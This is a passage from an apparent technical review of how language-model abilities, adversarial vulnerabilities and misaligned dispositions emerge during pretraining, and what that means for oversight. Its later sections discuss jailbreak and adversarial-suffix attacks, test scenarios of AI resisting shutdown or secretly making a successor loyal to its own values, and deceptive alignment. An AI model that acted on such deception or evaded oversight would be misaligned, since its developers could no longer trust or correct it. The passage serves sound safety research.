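"Two thirds" means two out of three heads in Pythia and OLMo, and can only be approximate for OLMoE's four. Pythia's date of 6 billion tokens is also too late, because the main series of checkpoints jumps from step 512 to step 3,000. A separate measurement found that one head already had a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues' rule, under which the rise begins around step 410.

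Multiplying the step number by 2.1 million is a safer way to calculate a checkpoint's token count than using Xu's list, which shows half the correct number for steps 8 and 64. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists 134 million tokens for step 64 of Pythia-160M, which matches the result of the multiplication.

The early heads included many that did not last. Xu compared the heads that passed the test when the circuit first formed with those that passed at the end, using the Jaccard overlap:

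heads in both sets / heads in either set.

The overlap between the early and final sets of heads was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Xu's counts for Pythia imply five early heads, two of which were among the final three, giving an overlap of 2 / (5 + 3 − 2) = 0.33. In OLMo, the overlap was low because more heads joined later; none of the early heads dropped out. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the two most selective early heads fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1.

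A head that fails the test may still contribute to the ability. Xu checked this by removing heads and measuring how often the model still predicted B. In Pythia, the three heads that dropped out had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text. Removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit formed but did not lower it at the end of training. One of OLMoE's former induction heads had instead started attending from a token to its earlier occurrence, which is also useful for induction. Removing this head alone still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end of training.

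The final figures are hard to interpret because the models were right only about 4–5% of the time by then. Removing heads early in training had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points in Pythia and OLMoE, so accuracy in both must have been above 10% at that point. Accuracy on this test therefore at least halved, although Xu describes the ability as stable while the heads behind it change.

The threshold of 50 can also let false findings through. When Xu replaced B with a randomly chosen position in Pythia, 99% of the resulting selectivities were below about 2 at every checkpoint tested. But the highest at each checkpoint ranged from 7 to 767, and at three of the five checkpoints it exceeded the highest real value. A single head above the threshold could be due to chance, so an overseer should confirm the finding by removing the head.

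These results support using circuit tools early in training to find out whether a mechanism exists. They give much less support for listing its parts at an early checkpoint and assuming the list will stay correct. The results also come from only one run per model. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, so the formation of its circuit can't be observed.

### Why induction features appear later than induction heads

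Using crosscoders, Ge and colleagues found that most induction features in Pythia-6.9B appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 21 to 210 billion tokens. Another study found that the first induction heads in Pythia-1B had formed by 2.1 billion tokens. Neither paper compares the two dates, but the gap could exist because the studies measured different things.

Xu tested whether a few heads can follow a general rule with arbitrary tokens. Ge and colleagues counted hundreds of separate features in natural text. One head could serve many of these features, and the model might keep learning finer distinctions about when to copy long after the head forms. The dates also mark different events. Xu recorded the first checkpoint at which a handful of heads passed a threshold, while Ge and colleagues described when most of a large group of features developed. Model size is a less likely explanation,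 because Aoyama and colleagues found that it had no effect on when the heads formed.

An overseer who relied on the features would therefore conclude that Pythia learned to copy at least ten times later than it did. The better tool depends on the question, because a test of attention patterns can detect the general mechanism, while a crosscoder may show what the model has learned to use it for.

### Abilities that arrive at random times

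Induction heads start to form at a fairly consistent point in training. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six training set-ups with three random seeds, the emergence step typically varied by 2% to 16%. The timing of abilities that depend on these heads can vary much more.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. They tested four simple abilities: copying a sequence of numbers, completing a word that had occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. They counted an ability as emerging at the first checkpoint where that token became the model's top prediction.

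The same ability appeared at widely different steps in models that differed only in their seed, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average and more reliably, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to copy the numbers. Identifying the recipient was harder, and most models with 160 million weights had not learned to do it by the end of training. Testing at step 20,000 could therefore give different results for two models that differed only in their seed.

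To find out what changed, the researchers compared the checkpoint where an ability first appeared with the one just before it. They ran the same prompt through both and replaced selected attention patterns in the earlier model with those from the later one. Everything else in the earlier model stayed the same, including the information each head copies from the positions it attends to. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads was enough to recover most of the improvement. In the copying task, the heads that mattered included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied. Before the change, both had spread their attention roughly evenly.

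The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what the task required, but mainly failed to attend to the right place in the prompt. However, the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery might be somewhat weaker on a new one. Across several prompts for the copying task in the 410-million-weight models, the sets of important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. The ability also appeared at different times for different prompts. The researchers excluded three of the ten models from this comparison because they failed on at least one prompt, although all ten had passed the original test.

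Artificial tasks show why the right attention pattern can take so long to learn. In one, the model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depended on whether an even or odd number of three particular input bits were 1. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply each time the model learned which inputs determined an output. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct inputs.

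The task was easy when each output depended on one input bit or on all 16, and hardest when it depended on about half. This fits the number of possible patterns, since there are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 32 input bits, the models learned almost no patterns except the simplest in 10,000 steps. Scores alone would therefore not distinguish a model on a plateau that is about to learn a task from one that never will.

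The natural-language experiments tested elementary abilities in small models and counted an ability as emergent only if it was present at the final checkpoint. They would therefore miss an ability that appeared and then vanished, as in-context learning did in the synthetic experiments described earlier.

### How exact scoring can create a jump

Some sudden improvements come from the way researchers score a task. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about apparent jumps between smaller and larger models, and the same reasoning applies to checkpoints of one model.

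Suppose an answer is n tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ. The table shows the effect for a ten-token answer.

| Probability per token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
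| 0.90 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90.4% |

Raising the per-token probability from 0.5 to 0.7 removes almost half of the loss but barely changes the exact-match score. On a test with 100 questions, a model with a per-token probability of 0.6 would have about a 55% chance of getting every answer wrong. Its developers might conclude that it had no ability and be surprised by the next few checkpoints, even though it had been improving steadily.

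This criticism does not apply to every jump. Kendiukhov notes that other studies also found jumps with continuous scores. In the study by Baherwani and colleagues, the answers were one token long, so there was no power of n to exaggerate the change. The probability of the correct token itself stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, which are mostly 1,000 steps apart.

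Probability is still an imperfect measure of progress. If g is the model's score for the correct token relative to all the others combined, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

Raising g from −6 to −2 increases p from 0.2% to 12%, and an equal rise from −2 to 2 increases p from 12% to 88%. Steady growth in g would therefore also look fairly sudden on a plot of p. A plot of log p would show more of the early growth.

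The better evidence that the jumps are real comes from inside the models. The attention patterns changed between the same two checkpoints, and transplanting them restored the ability. In the artificial tasks, even the training loss stayed flat before it fell, and loss is the kind of continuous measure that the criticism recommends. A model can also learn a single pattern abruptly while its overall loss falls smoothly, because the overall loss averages over a very large number of patterns learned at different times.

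A jump may matter just as much to an overseer whatever its cause. A ten-step computer attack that fails if any step goes wrong is a real exact-match task, and its success rate would follow the last column of the table. The continuous score is useful because it gives earlier warning.

### Progress before the jump

Grokking is the clearest case of progress that ordinary scores miss. A model first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new ones right. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned.

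The model represents each number as an angle on several circles, with frequencies w = 2πk/113 for a few whole numbers k. It combines the angles of the inputs a and b using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and gives each possible answer c a score that depends on the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over its frequencies. Every term in that sum reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer.

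Once they knew the frequencies, the researchers could measure the algorithm separately from the memorised answers. They calculated the loss using only the parts of the output at those frequencies, and again with those parts removed. The model had memorised its training data by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the data). From then until about epoch 9,400, the general algorithm grew by both measures, while the loss on new examples stayed high. That loss then fell quickly as the model shed its memorised answers.

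Someone overseeing a model during training could not have repeated this analysis directly, because the researchers learned which frequencies to track from the finished model. Language models also usually see most of their training text only a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise everything first. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from the abrupt learning in their study, because the training loss had not yet fallen when that learning began.

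Later work has nonetheless found hidden progress in language models. The transplanted attention patterns are one example, and the probe for plural subjects in *Learning to Read Out*, which succeeded while the model's choice of verb was at chance, is another. Xu reports a possible warning sign that does not require a label for the ability. It starts from one head's output at the second A across all 2,000 test sequences. If pᵢ is the share of the squared output that lies along the i-th independent direction, the participation ratio is

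PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

or roughly the number of directions that the head uses. The table follows the strongest final induction head in Pythia-1B.

| Step | Tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 134 million | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
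| 143,000 | 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The head's output had become much more varied by step 256, although the head still showed no special attention to B. Xu found that the ratio was raised at or before the formation of all ten final induction heads in the three models. The ratio also rises in attention sinks and in general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so it can flag a head but not show what the head will do. Because Xu chose the ten heads for their final role, the result is little help in estimating how often a raised ratio would be a false alarm.

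### Forecasting an ability from a weaker model

Fine-tuning is another way to predict when an ability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that did no better than chance on a task when given a few examples in the prompt, and trained them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at an earlier point in scaling than prompted ones did, and more fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still.

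The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship and used it to predict where the ability would appear with prompting alone. They tested the method on four established benchmarks, including school mathematics problems and a broad general-knowledge exam. In some cases, they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

The later results on random seeds suggest that such forecasts need wide margins of error. If the same ability can appear at very different steps in otherwise identical runs, a curve fitted to one run may mispredict the next. The difference between runs may be smaller on a large benchmark, where averaging over many questions smooths out the jumps on individual prompts, but Baherwani and colleagues did not test this.

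Success after fine-tuning also does not prove that the model already had the ability. Zhong and Andreas got random transformers to add numbers by training only their embeddings, so enough training on a task can create an ability the model lacked. This doesn't matter for forecasts, which only need to be right about the later model. An overseer who wants to know what the current checkpoint contains should fine-tune the step-0 model in the same way and compare the results.

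### Loss, token count or ability test

A developer could judge whether a checkpoint is ready for inspection by its loss, the number of tokens it has been trained on, or its result on a direct test of an ability. A direct test is the best guide for the ability it covers, because only the test measures whether that model has learned it.

The pretraining loss is continuous and takes little compute to measure, and Kendiukhov describes it as a better predictor of abilities than model size. Its main weakness is that it averages over everything the model has learned. For Pythia-160M, *Reading Without a Reader* reports a loss of 11.04 at step 2, 6.57 at step 512 and 4.71 at step 2,000. About 70% of this fall happened by step 512, when induction heads were only beginning to form. Loss values also depend on the test text and the vocabulary, so a threshold from one model family may not suit another.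 Even within a family, the loss can't show which of two models trained from different seeds has learned to copy.

Token counts are even less reliable when the training set-up changes, for example when the batch size is different. They work best for a single well-understood mechanism in a familiar set-up, where a rule like the one from Aoyama and colleagues can indicate when to start looking for it.

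The test should use many prompts and a continuous score, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. A pass would show that the mechanism exists and that removing parts of it can have a measurable effect, which gives circuit analysis something to explain. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack only a few attention patterns. After a failure, an overseer can look for those patterns directly, for example by using the prefix-matching score for induction heads, or briefly fine-tune the checkpoint.

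The components that enable a model to pass a test can change after it first passes, as Xu found with induction heads and Bayazit and colleagues found with grammatical features. Any explanation of how the model passes therefore needs checking again at later checkpoints.

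## What adversarial inputs show on untrained and early models

Ability tests measure what a checkpoint can do, while adversarial tests are meant to show how the model might act outside its training data. An attack can change a model's output without revealing a disposition, meaning a tendency the model would also show on other inputs. The distinction between a changed output and a disposition matters most early in training, when outputs are easy to change and the model may have no dispositions.

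Several mathematical results show that adversarial searches can succeed on networks with random weights, although Barnett argued that adversarial testers have nothing to find in an untrained model because every input produces random tokens.

### Small changes that flip a random network

Researchers first noticed adversarial examples in trained image classifiers, where a very small change to an image can alter the answer. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that many random networks have them too. The networks they studied take a list of d numbers and return one number, whose sign is the network's decision.

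The simplest case is a linear function with random weights:

f(x) = w · x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ.

Suppose each weight has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the input has length √d, so that its entries have a typical size of 1. The output then has variance ‖x‖²/d = 1 and a typical size of about 1. The list of weights also has a length of about 1. The shortest change that brings the output to zero is

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²,

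which has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, or about 1. A slightly longer step in the same direction flips the sign. Relative to the input, the change has a size of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, this is 1/64, or about 1.6% of the input's length.

Such a small change is enough because it moves all 4,096 entries in directions that push the output the same way, so their small effects add up. In a random change of the same length, the effects mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by only 0.016. An attacker therefore needs the right direction, which the gradient provides.

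Daniely and Schacham's theorem gives nearly the same scale for networks with several layers. If each layer is much narrower than the one before, a change to the input x of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the output for most random weights. Gradient descent with small enough steps finds such a change.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to two-layer networks wider than their input. One gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example because these networks behave almost linearly over distances much shorter than the input vector. In experiments with one hidden layer, the method flipped the network's output for every sampled input once the input dimension and the layer's width both exceeded about 50. It also worked on networks with up to six hidden layers,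 but these needed larger dimensions before it succeeded on every input.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for any fixed depth and a wide range of layer widths. They also showed that the result can fail if the depth grows quickly enough with the input dimension, because a random network can then compute an almost constant function, so no nearby input changes the output's sign. A failed attack on an untrained network may therefore mean only that the input hardly affects the output.

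Later proofs cover more kinds of network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the results to other nonlinear functions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covered convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in the input.

Daniely's proof, which uses no task or training data, is also the clearest explanation of why the flips require no learning. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input makes no difference on average. If every nonlinear function in the network is odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), then changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output. The output is therefore positive for half of the rotated versions of an input and negative for the other half. In a space with thousands of dimensions,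 nearly every point in one half lies close to the other half, so a small change to the input is usually enough to flip the output's sign.

These theorems concern networks whose inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts. A text attack on a language model has to replace whole tokens, so the 1.6% figure does not apply to prompts.

### Comparing attacks with a null model

An adversarial example in a trained network is weak evidence of learning if a random network would have one too. Daniely and Schacham also trained small networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using inputs with a norm of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. The random-network theorem predicts a distance of about one unit, ignoring logarithmic factors. Training may have changed that distance, but we could not tell that the networks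 had been trained just from finding adversarial examples nearby.

Bubeck and colleagues point out that random ReLU networks also have "universal" perturbations, which work on many inputs. In their two-layer networks, a step in one fixed direction, which depends on the weights but not on the input, can replace the gradient step. An overseer who finds a trigger that works across many inputs should therefore check how easily the same search finds one in a random network before treating it as better evidence than an attack on a single input.

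An attacker can make even a network with random weights perform a chosen task. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker adds a pattern to the input that makes the network do a task it wasn't trained for, without changing the weights. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced the attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). It worked well on trained image classifiers but usually reached much lower accuracy on random ones. Only one of the random architectures came close to its trained counterparts.

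The 2018 paper suggested that reprogramming might have failed on random networks for a simple reason, such as badly scaled weights, rather than because they lacked learned structure. Englert and Lazić (*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, 2022) later found that untrained networks were also vulnerable if their batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, had suitable starting values. They also proved that random two-layer networks no wider than their input can be reprogrammed to reach arbitrarily high accuracy on certain artificial tasks.

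The attacker's pattern supplies the task in these experiments, much as the trained embeddings did in Zhong and Andreas's random transformers. Englert and Lazić proved that reprogramming can fail after a two-layer network has learned certain simple datasets, so training can make the attack harder. A change in attack success between two checkpoints could therefore come from the scale of the activations or the shape of the learned function, even if the model's tendencies stayed the same.

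### Sampling from an untrained language model

Harmful text is far harder to get from an untrained language model than a change of sign is from a random classifier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and nearly even probabilities, a particular ten-token string has a probability of about

(1/50,000)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷.

Many different strings could count as harmful, but an untrained model is still very unlikely to produce one. If 100 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would make sense at each position, the chance of ten sensible tokens in a row is (100/50,000)¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷. A developer who drew a trillion samples would almost certainly see no coherent sentence.

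Trying many prompts improves the odds only slightly. In the earlier example of an untrained transformer, token scores had a standard deviation of about 0.64. If the scores for different prompts were independent, the best of a million prompts would raise the probability of a chosen next token from 0.002% to about 0.04%. Even if all ten tokens received that boost at once, the string's probability would be below 10⁻³⁴. A guided search could do better than random trial, but Barnett's claim holds up well in practice for ordinary text prompts.

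The absence of bad behaviour in an untrained or early model doesn't show how the model will behave after training. If a million samples contain no harmful answer, the usual statistical bound correctly puts the rate of harmful answers below about three in a million, but that bound applies only to the model at its current stage, when nobody would deploy it.

Training soon makes real text much more likely. At a loss of L nats per token, a typical ten-token passage has a probability of e^(−10L). For Pythia-160M, using the losses given earlier, that probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸ at step 2, 3 × 10⁻²⁹ at step 512 and 4 × 10⁻²¹ at step 2,000. Any one passage is still extremely unlikely, so testers need to look for a kind of behaviour rather than an exact string.

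Comparing the probabilities of a harmful string and a harmless one avoids the need to sample rare outputs, but it needs a baseline as well. In the same untrained transformer, the log-probabilities of two unrelated ten-token strings would typically differ by about

0.64 × √10 × √2 ≈ 2.9 nats,

which is a factor of about 17. An overseer might take this for a preference for the harmful string, although it comes only from the random weights.

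Forced-choice questions can mislead in the same way. An overseer might ask an untrained model whether it would resist being shut down and compare its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". One will be higher, even if both are tiny. The answers may also look consistent because an untrained transformer's final states are similar to one another, as Li and colleagues found.

A rough calculation suggests that, with half of all random seeds, this effect could make a model give the same answer to at least 73% of the questions. The calculation assumes that the output weights are random and that every pair of questions has a similarity of 0.46, the average in the 12-layer model. A model that answered "Yes" to 73 of 100 questions about resisting shutdown would seem disposed to resist it, but a different seed might produce mostly "No". Testers can expose the bias by rewording half of the questions so that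 "No" becomes the worrying answer, and by giving the same questions to the step-0 checkpoint.

### Harmful completions from a base model

Adversarial testing becomes more useful once a model can produce coherent text, but jailbreaking still doesn't apply to an ordinary base model, which has finished pretraining and has had no post-training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, and such a model hasn't been trained to refuse anything.

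Testers can instead give a base model the beginning of a harmful text and see how the model continues it. If the continuation is plausible, the model has learned what kind of text is likely to follow such an opening, and perhaps some of the relevant facts. This doesn't show that the model has a harmful aim, because the same model would continue the opening of a recipe with cooking instructions.

A better way to test for a disposition is to vary the surrounding document, for example by placing the same subject in a crime novel, a safety manual and a news report. If the harmful material appears only where the document calls for it, the model is probably just predicting the document. Harmful material that keeps appearing where the context gives no reason for it would be more worrying, but testers would still need to compare the result with an earlier checkpoint and look for flaws in the training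 data that might explain it.

A base model's behavior can still matter after post-training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns learned in pretraining are hard to remove later. Post-training may teach a model to refuse without erasing the underlying knowledge, and earlier studies have found that further training on harmless data can weaken refusals. An overseer can therefore use completions from a base checkpoint to see what might return if those refusals fail.

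### Willingness and competence

A harmful request succeeds only if the model tries to answer and can produce a useful answer. For a given set of requests,

P(useful harmful answer) = P(model tries) × P(answer is useful | model tries).

Willingness is the probability that the model tries, and competence is the probability that its attempt is useful. Willingness here describes behaviour and does not imply intention.

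The invented numbers below show how a single attack success rate can mislead.

| Model | Willingness | Competence | Useful harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Finished base model | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Post-trained model | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Post-trained model under attack | 90% | 60% | 54% |

The early checkpoint has the lowest success rate even though it never refuses. Testers who tracked only the last column during pretraining would see the rate rise from 1% to 38% and might conclude that training was making the model more willing to do harm. In this example, the whole increase came from greater competence, and willingness fell slightly.

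StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, measures both parts. A refusal gets no credit, and any other answer is scored on how specific and convincing it is. They found that some attacks that overcame refusals also made the answers worse, which is why the invented example has competence falling from 80% to 60%. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have overstated the danger of those attacks.

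Testers could estimate an early checkpoint's competence with harmless questions of similar difficulty, ideally after some elicitation. If the model cannot explain ordinary chemistry, its failure to explain dangerous chemistry is almost no evidence about its willingness. Testers should also read beyond the opening of an answer, because some automated attacks search for an input that makes the model begin by agreeing, and an early checkpoint might do so and then continue with nonsense.

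Competence does not explain every difference in attack success. In the pretraining experiment described next, the model trained without safety data was among the weakest at trivia questions, yet it produced the most unsafe completions under ordinary sampling.

### When to add safety data

Maini and colleagues added safety training to pretraining. They reported that this reduced the attack success rate on standard benchmarks from 38.8% to 8.4% without reducing performance on general tasks. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) then varied when this training began.

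They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. The safety data had three parts:

- passages on harmful subjects, rewritten to keep useful facts and explain the dangers
- conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request
- harmful passages with a special marker inserted at random positions, so that the model learned to associate the marker with such text.

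The researchers introduced this safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens in separate runs, and left it out of a fourth. Before they introduced it, the models trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. They also ran versions without the marker.

The tests covered the finished base models, the same models after instruction tuning that included some safety training, and the models again after fine-tuning on school mathematics. In one set, the models generated text by sampling from the ten most likely tokens. In another, SafeBeam generated several candidate continuations and discarded those in which the model gave the harm marker a high probability. The table shows which starting points gave the most robust models.

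| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Automated search for adversarial suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Starting at 20% gave the best results under ordinary sampling, but no starting point was best in every test. The evidence for waiting until 60% is weaker, because the advantage did not last through the mathematics fine-tuning. The variation reported for ordinary sampling is across five random seeds and probably understates how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the pretraining.

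Earlier safety data also made safe and unsafe passages easier for a linear probe to separate, especially when the data included the marker. The gains were small, with final-layer AUROC for the base models between roughly 0.78 and 0.82 across all schedules. Probes on the first layer scored about 0.60 to 0.70. The study compared the schedules with one another but not with an untrained model, so it does not show how much of the separation comes from the words in the passages.

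The model trained with safety data from the start therefore had the clearest internal distinction between safe and unsafe text, but it was not the safest under ordinary sampling. Part of the reason may be that ordinary sampling does not use the marker, so a model can represent the distinction without its answers reflecting it. SafeBeam uses the marker to apply the model's ability to recognise harmful text directly.

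Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more durable safe behaviour if it first absorbs ordinary, safe text. They also considered that very early safety data might interfere with learning basic language, but found little support for this in their ability tests.

| Safety data begins after | Tokens left in the run | Average benchmark accuracy | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
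| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The model that started at 0% had the highest average accuracy and did best on trivia. Its greater knowledge could have made some of its harmful completions more convincing, which would raise its attack success rate even if it were no more likely to comply. The study did not separate likelihood of complying from competence, so this is a guess.

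The experiment changed the amount of safety data as well as its timing. A run that introduced safety data from the start had 25% more tokens left for it than one that waited until 20% of the way through training, and two and a half times as many as one that waited until 60%. More safety data did not make the models safer under ordinary sampling, but isolating the effect of timing would require runs with the same amount of safety data at each starting point.

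A lower attack success rate can also come from refusing too much. With ordinary sampling, models that received safety data earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests, so excessive refusal does not explain their robustness. SafeBeam made these models refuse harmless requests slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

These results bear on Barnett's concern that some pretraining must happen before oversight can work. Developers can control what a model reads from step 0, even if they cannot yet learn much by attacking it. The delayed runs did this by starting with filtered text, but filtering alone was not enough, since the model trained only on safe text gave the most unsafe completions. The first delayed start came after 120 billion tokens, long after basic circuits such as induction heads usually form. The researchers attacked only finished models,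 and an attack on the 20% checkpoint might have given a different ranking.

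## When deception and other targets of oversight can exist

An oversight tool may work on a checkpoint that doesn't yet contain what the overseer is looking for. Some targets require much more of a model than others. A model only has to distinguish kinds of text to represent harmful content, but it would also need an aim, knowledge of its own training and a reason to hide in order to deceive its developers strategically.

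### Representing harmful content

An exploratory report posted on a web forum followed how Olmo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, represents harmful requests. It covered 39 checkpoints from step 0 to the finished assistant and seven kinds of harm, such as violence and financial crime. For each kind, the researchers averaged the model's activations h on harmful prompts and subtracted the average on harmless ones:

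d = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless).

Researchers can use the direction d as a probe, because a harmful prompt's activation should lie further along it. They can also add d to the activations to steer the model.

The direction seemed to work as a probe almost from the start, with an AUROC of around 0.9 at early checkpoints. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, and many could be identified by particular words. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in a different vocabulary, early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but for violence and privacy they stayed near the maximum even at step 0. The untrained model scored close to chance only when the harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with the dangerous content replaced. Scores on that test then rose through training roughly as expected. Paraphrasing the harmless copies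 raised the early scores again, because the two sets then differed in sentence structure.

The researchers also used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished assistant, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of prompts without steering. The earliest directions made its answers incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly and predictably, and those from post-training had much larger effects. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists Olmo 3 checkpoints, with the first stage of pretraining ending at step 1,413,814. If that list is for the same size of model, step 100,000 is about 7% of the way through that stage.

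That date is approximate, since usable directions could have formed well before the first checkpoint that showed them. The test also measures whether an early direction works in the finished model, so it could miss a direction that the model used for harm at step 10,000 but that failed later because the model's axes had turned, as many did in Pythia. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated the original prompts well throughout pretraining but did worse after post-training, while those from about step 80,000 worked in both phases. The report is informal and covers only one model and one layer, which was chosen because it worked best in the finished assistant. It is reasonable evidence that directions for harm become reusable fairly early in pretraining, and much stronger evidence that a probe for harm needs carefully matched prompts.

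A model needs a representation of harm to refuse harmful requests, so having one does not make it dangerous. How the model tends to behave is a separate target of oversight.

### Holding a stable disposition

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model later behaves. Their term "alignment prior" means the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to play a character, such as an AI assistant.

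They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining with higher-quality data. One model received ordinary data, and another received data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

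The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the rest to test whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

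| Pretraining data | Questions with related synthetic documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The held-back questions provide better evidence because the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question in the first group, so a model could answer those by recalling what AI systems did in very similar stories. On the held-back questions, documents about aligned AI still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while documents about misaligned AI had no effect. The evidence that ordinary discussion of AI makes models less aligned therefore comes mainly from the filtered model.

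Each question appeared with its two answers in both orders, which removes the kind of bias towards one answer that an untrained model can show. A model that could not understand the questions would therefore score about 50%, so an early checkpoint would look alarmingly misaligned on this test before it had any disposition at all. Incomprehension could explain a score of 45% much more easily than a score of 6%.

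Some of the effect lasted through post-training, in which the models first imitated good answers and then learned from pairs of better and worse ones. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first group of questions, against 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up more aligned than the ordinary one, reversing the order an overseer would have seen by comparing the two base models.

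The disposition was also easy to change late in pretraining. Adding 500 million tokens of synthetic text during midtraining, or in a short extra stage at the very end, changed the base models' choices more than spreading about ten times as much over the whole run. After post-training, misalignment was 13.2% for the model trained on text about aligned AI throughout and 15.2% for the one trained on such text only at the end. A reassuring test result at 90% of pretraining could therefore no longer hold by the end.

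Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition and did not use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now common. Their models were also too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks. The experiment shows that pretraining can give the assistant character a lasting tendency, but not that the tendency would survive every later stage of training.

### Knowing that it is a model in training

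A model can learn a great deal about machine learning without applying any of it to itself. Hubinger makes this distinction in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited transcript of a talk from the time of GPT-3. Language models learn facts about gradient descent because they have to predict research papers. Situational awareness also requires the model to recognise that it is itself being trained.

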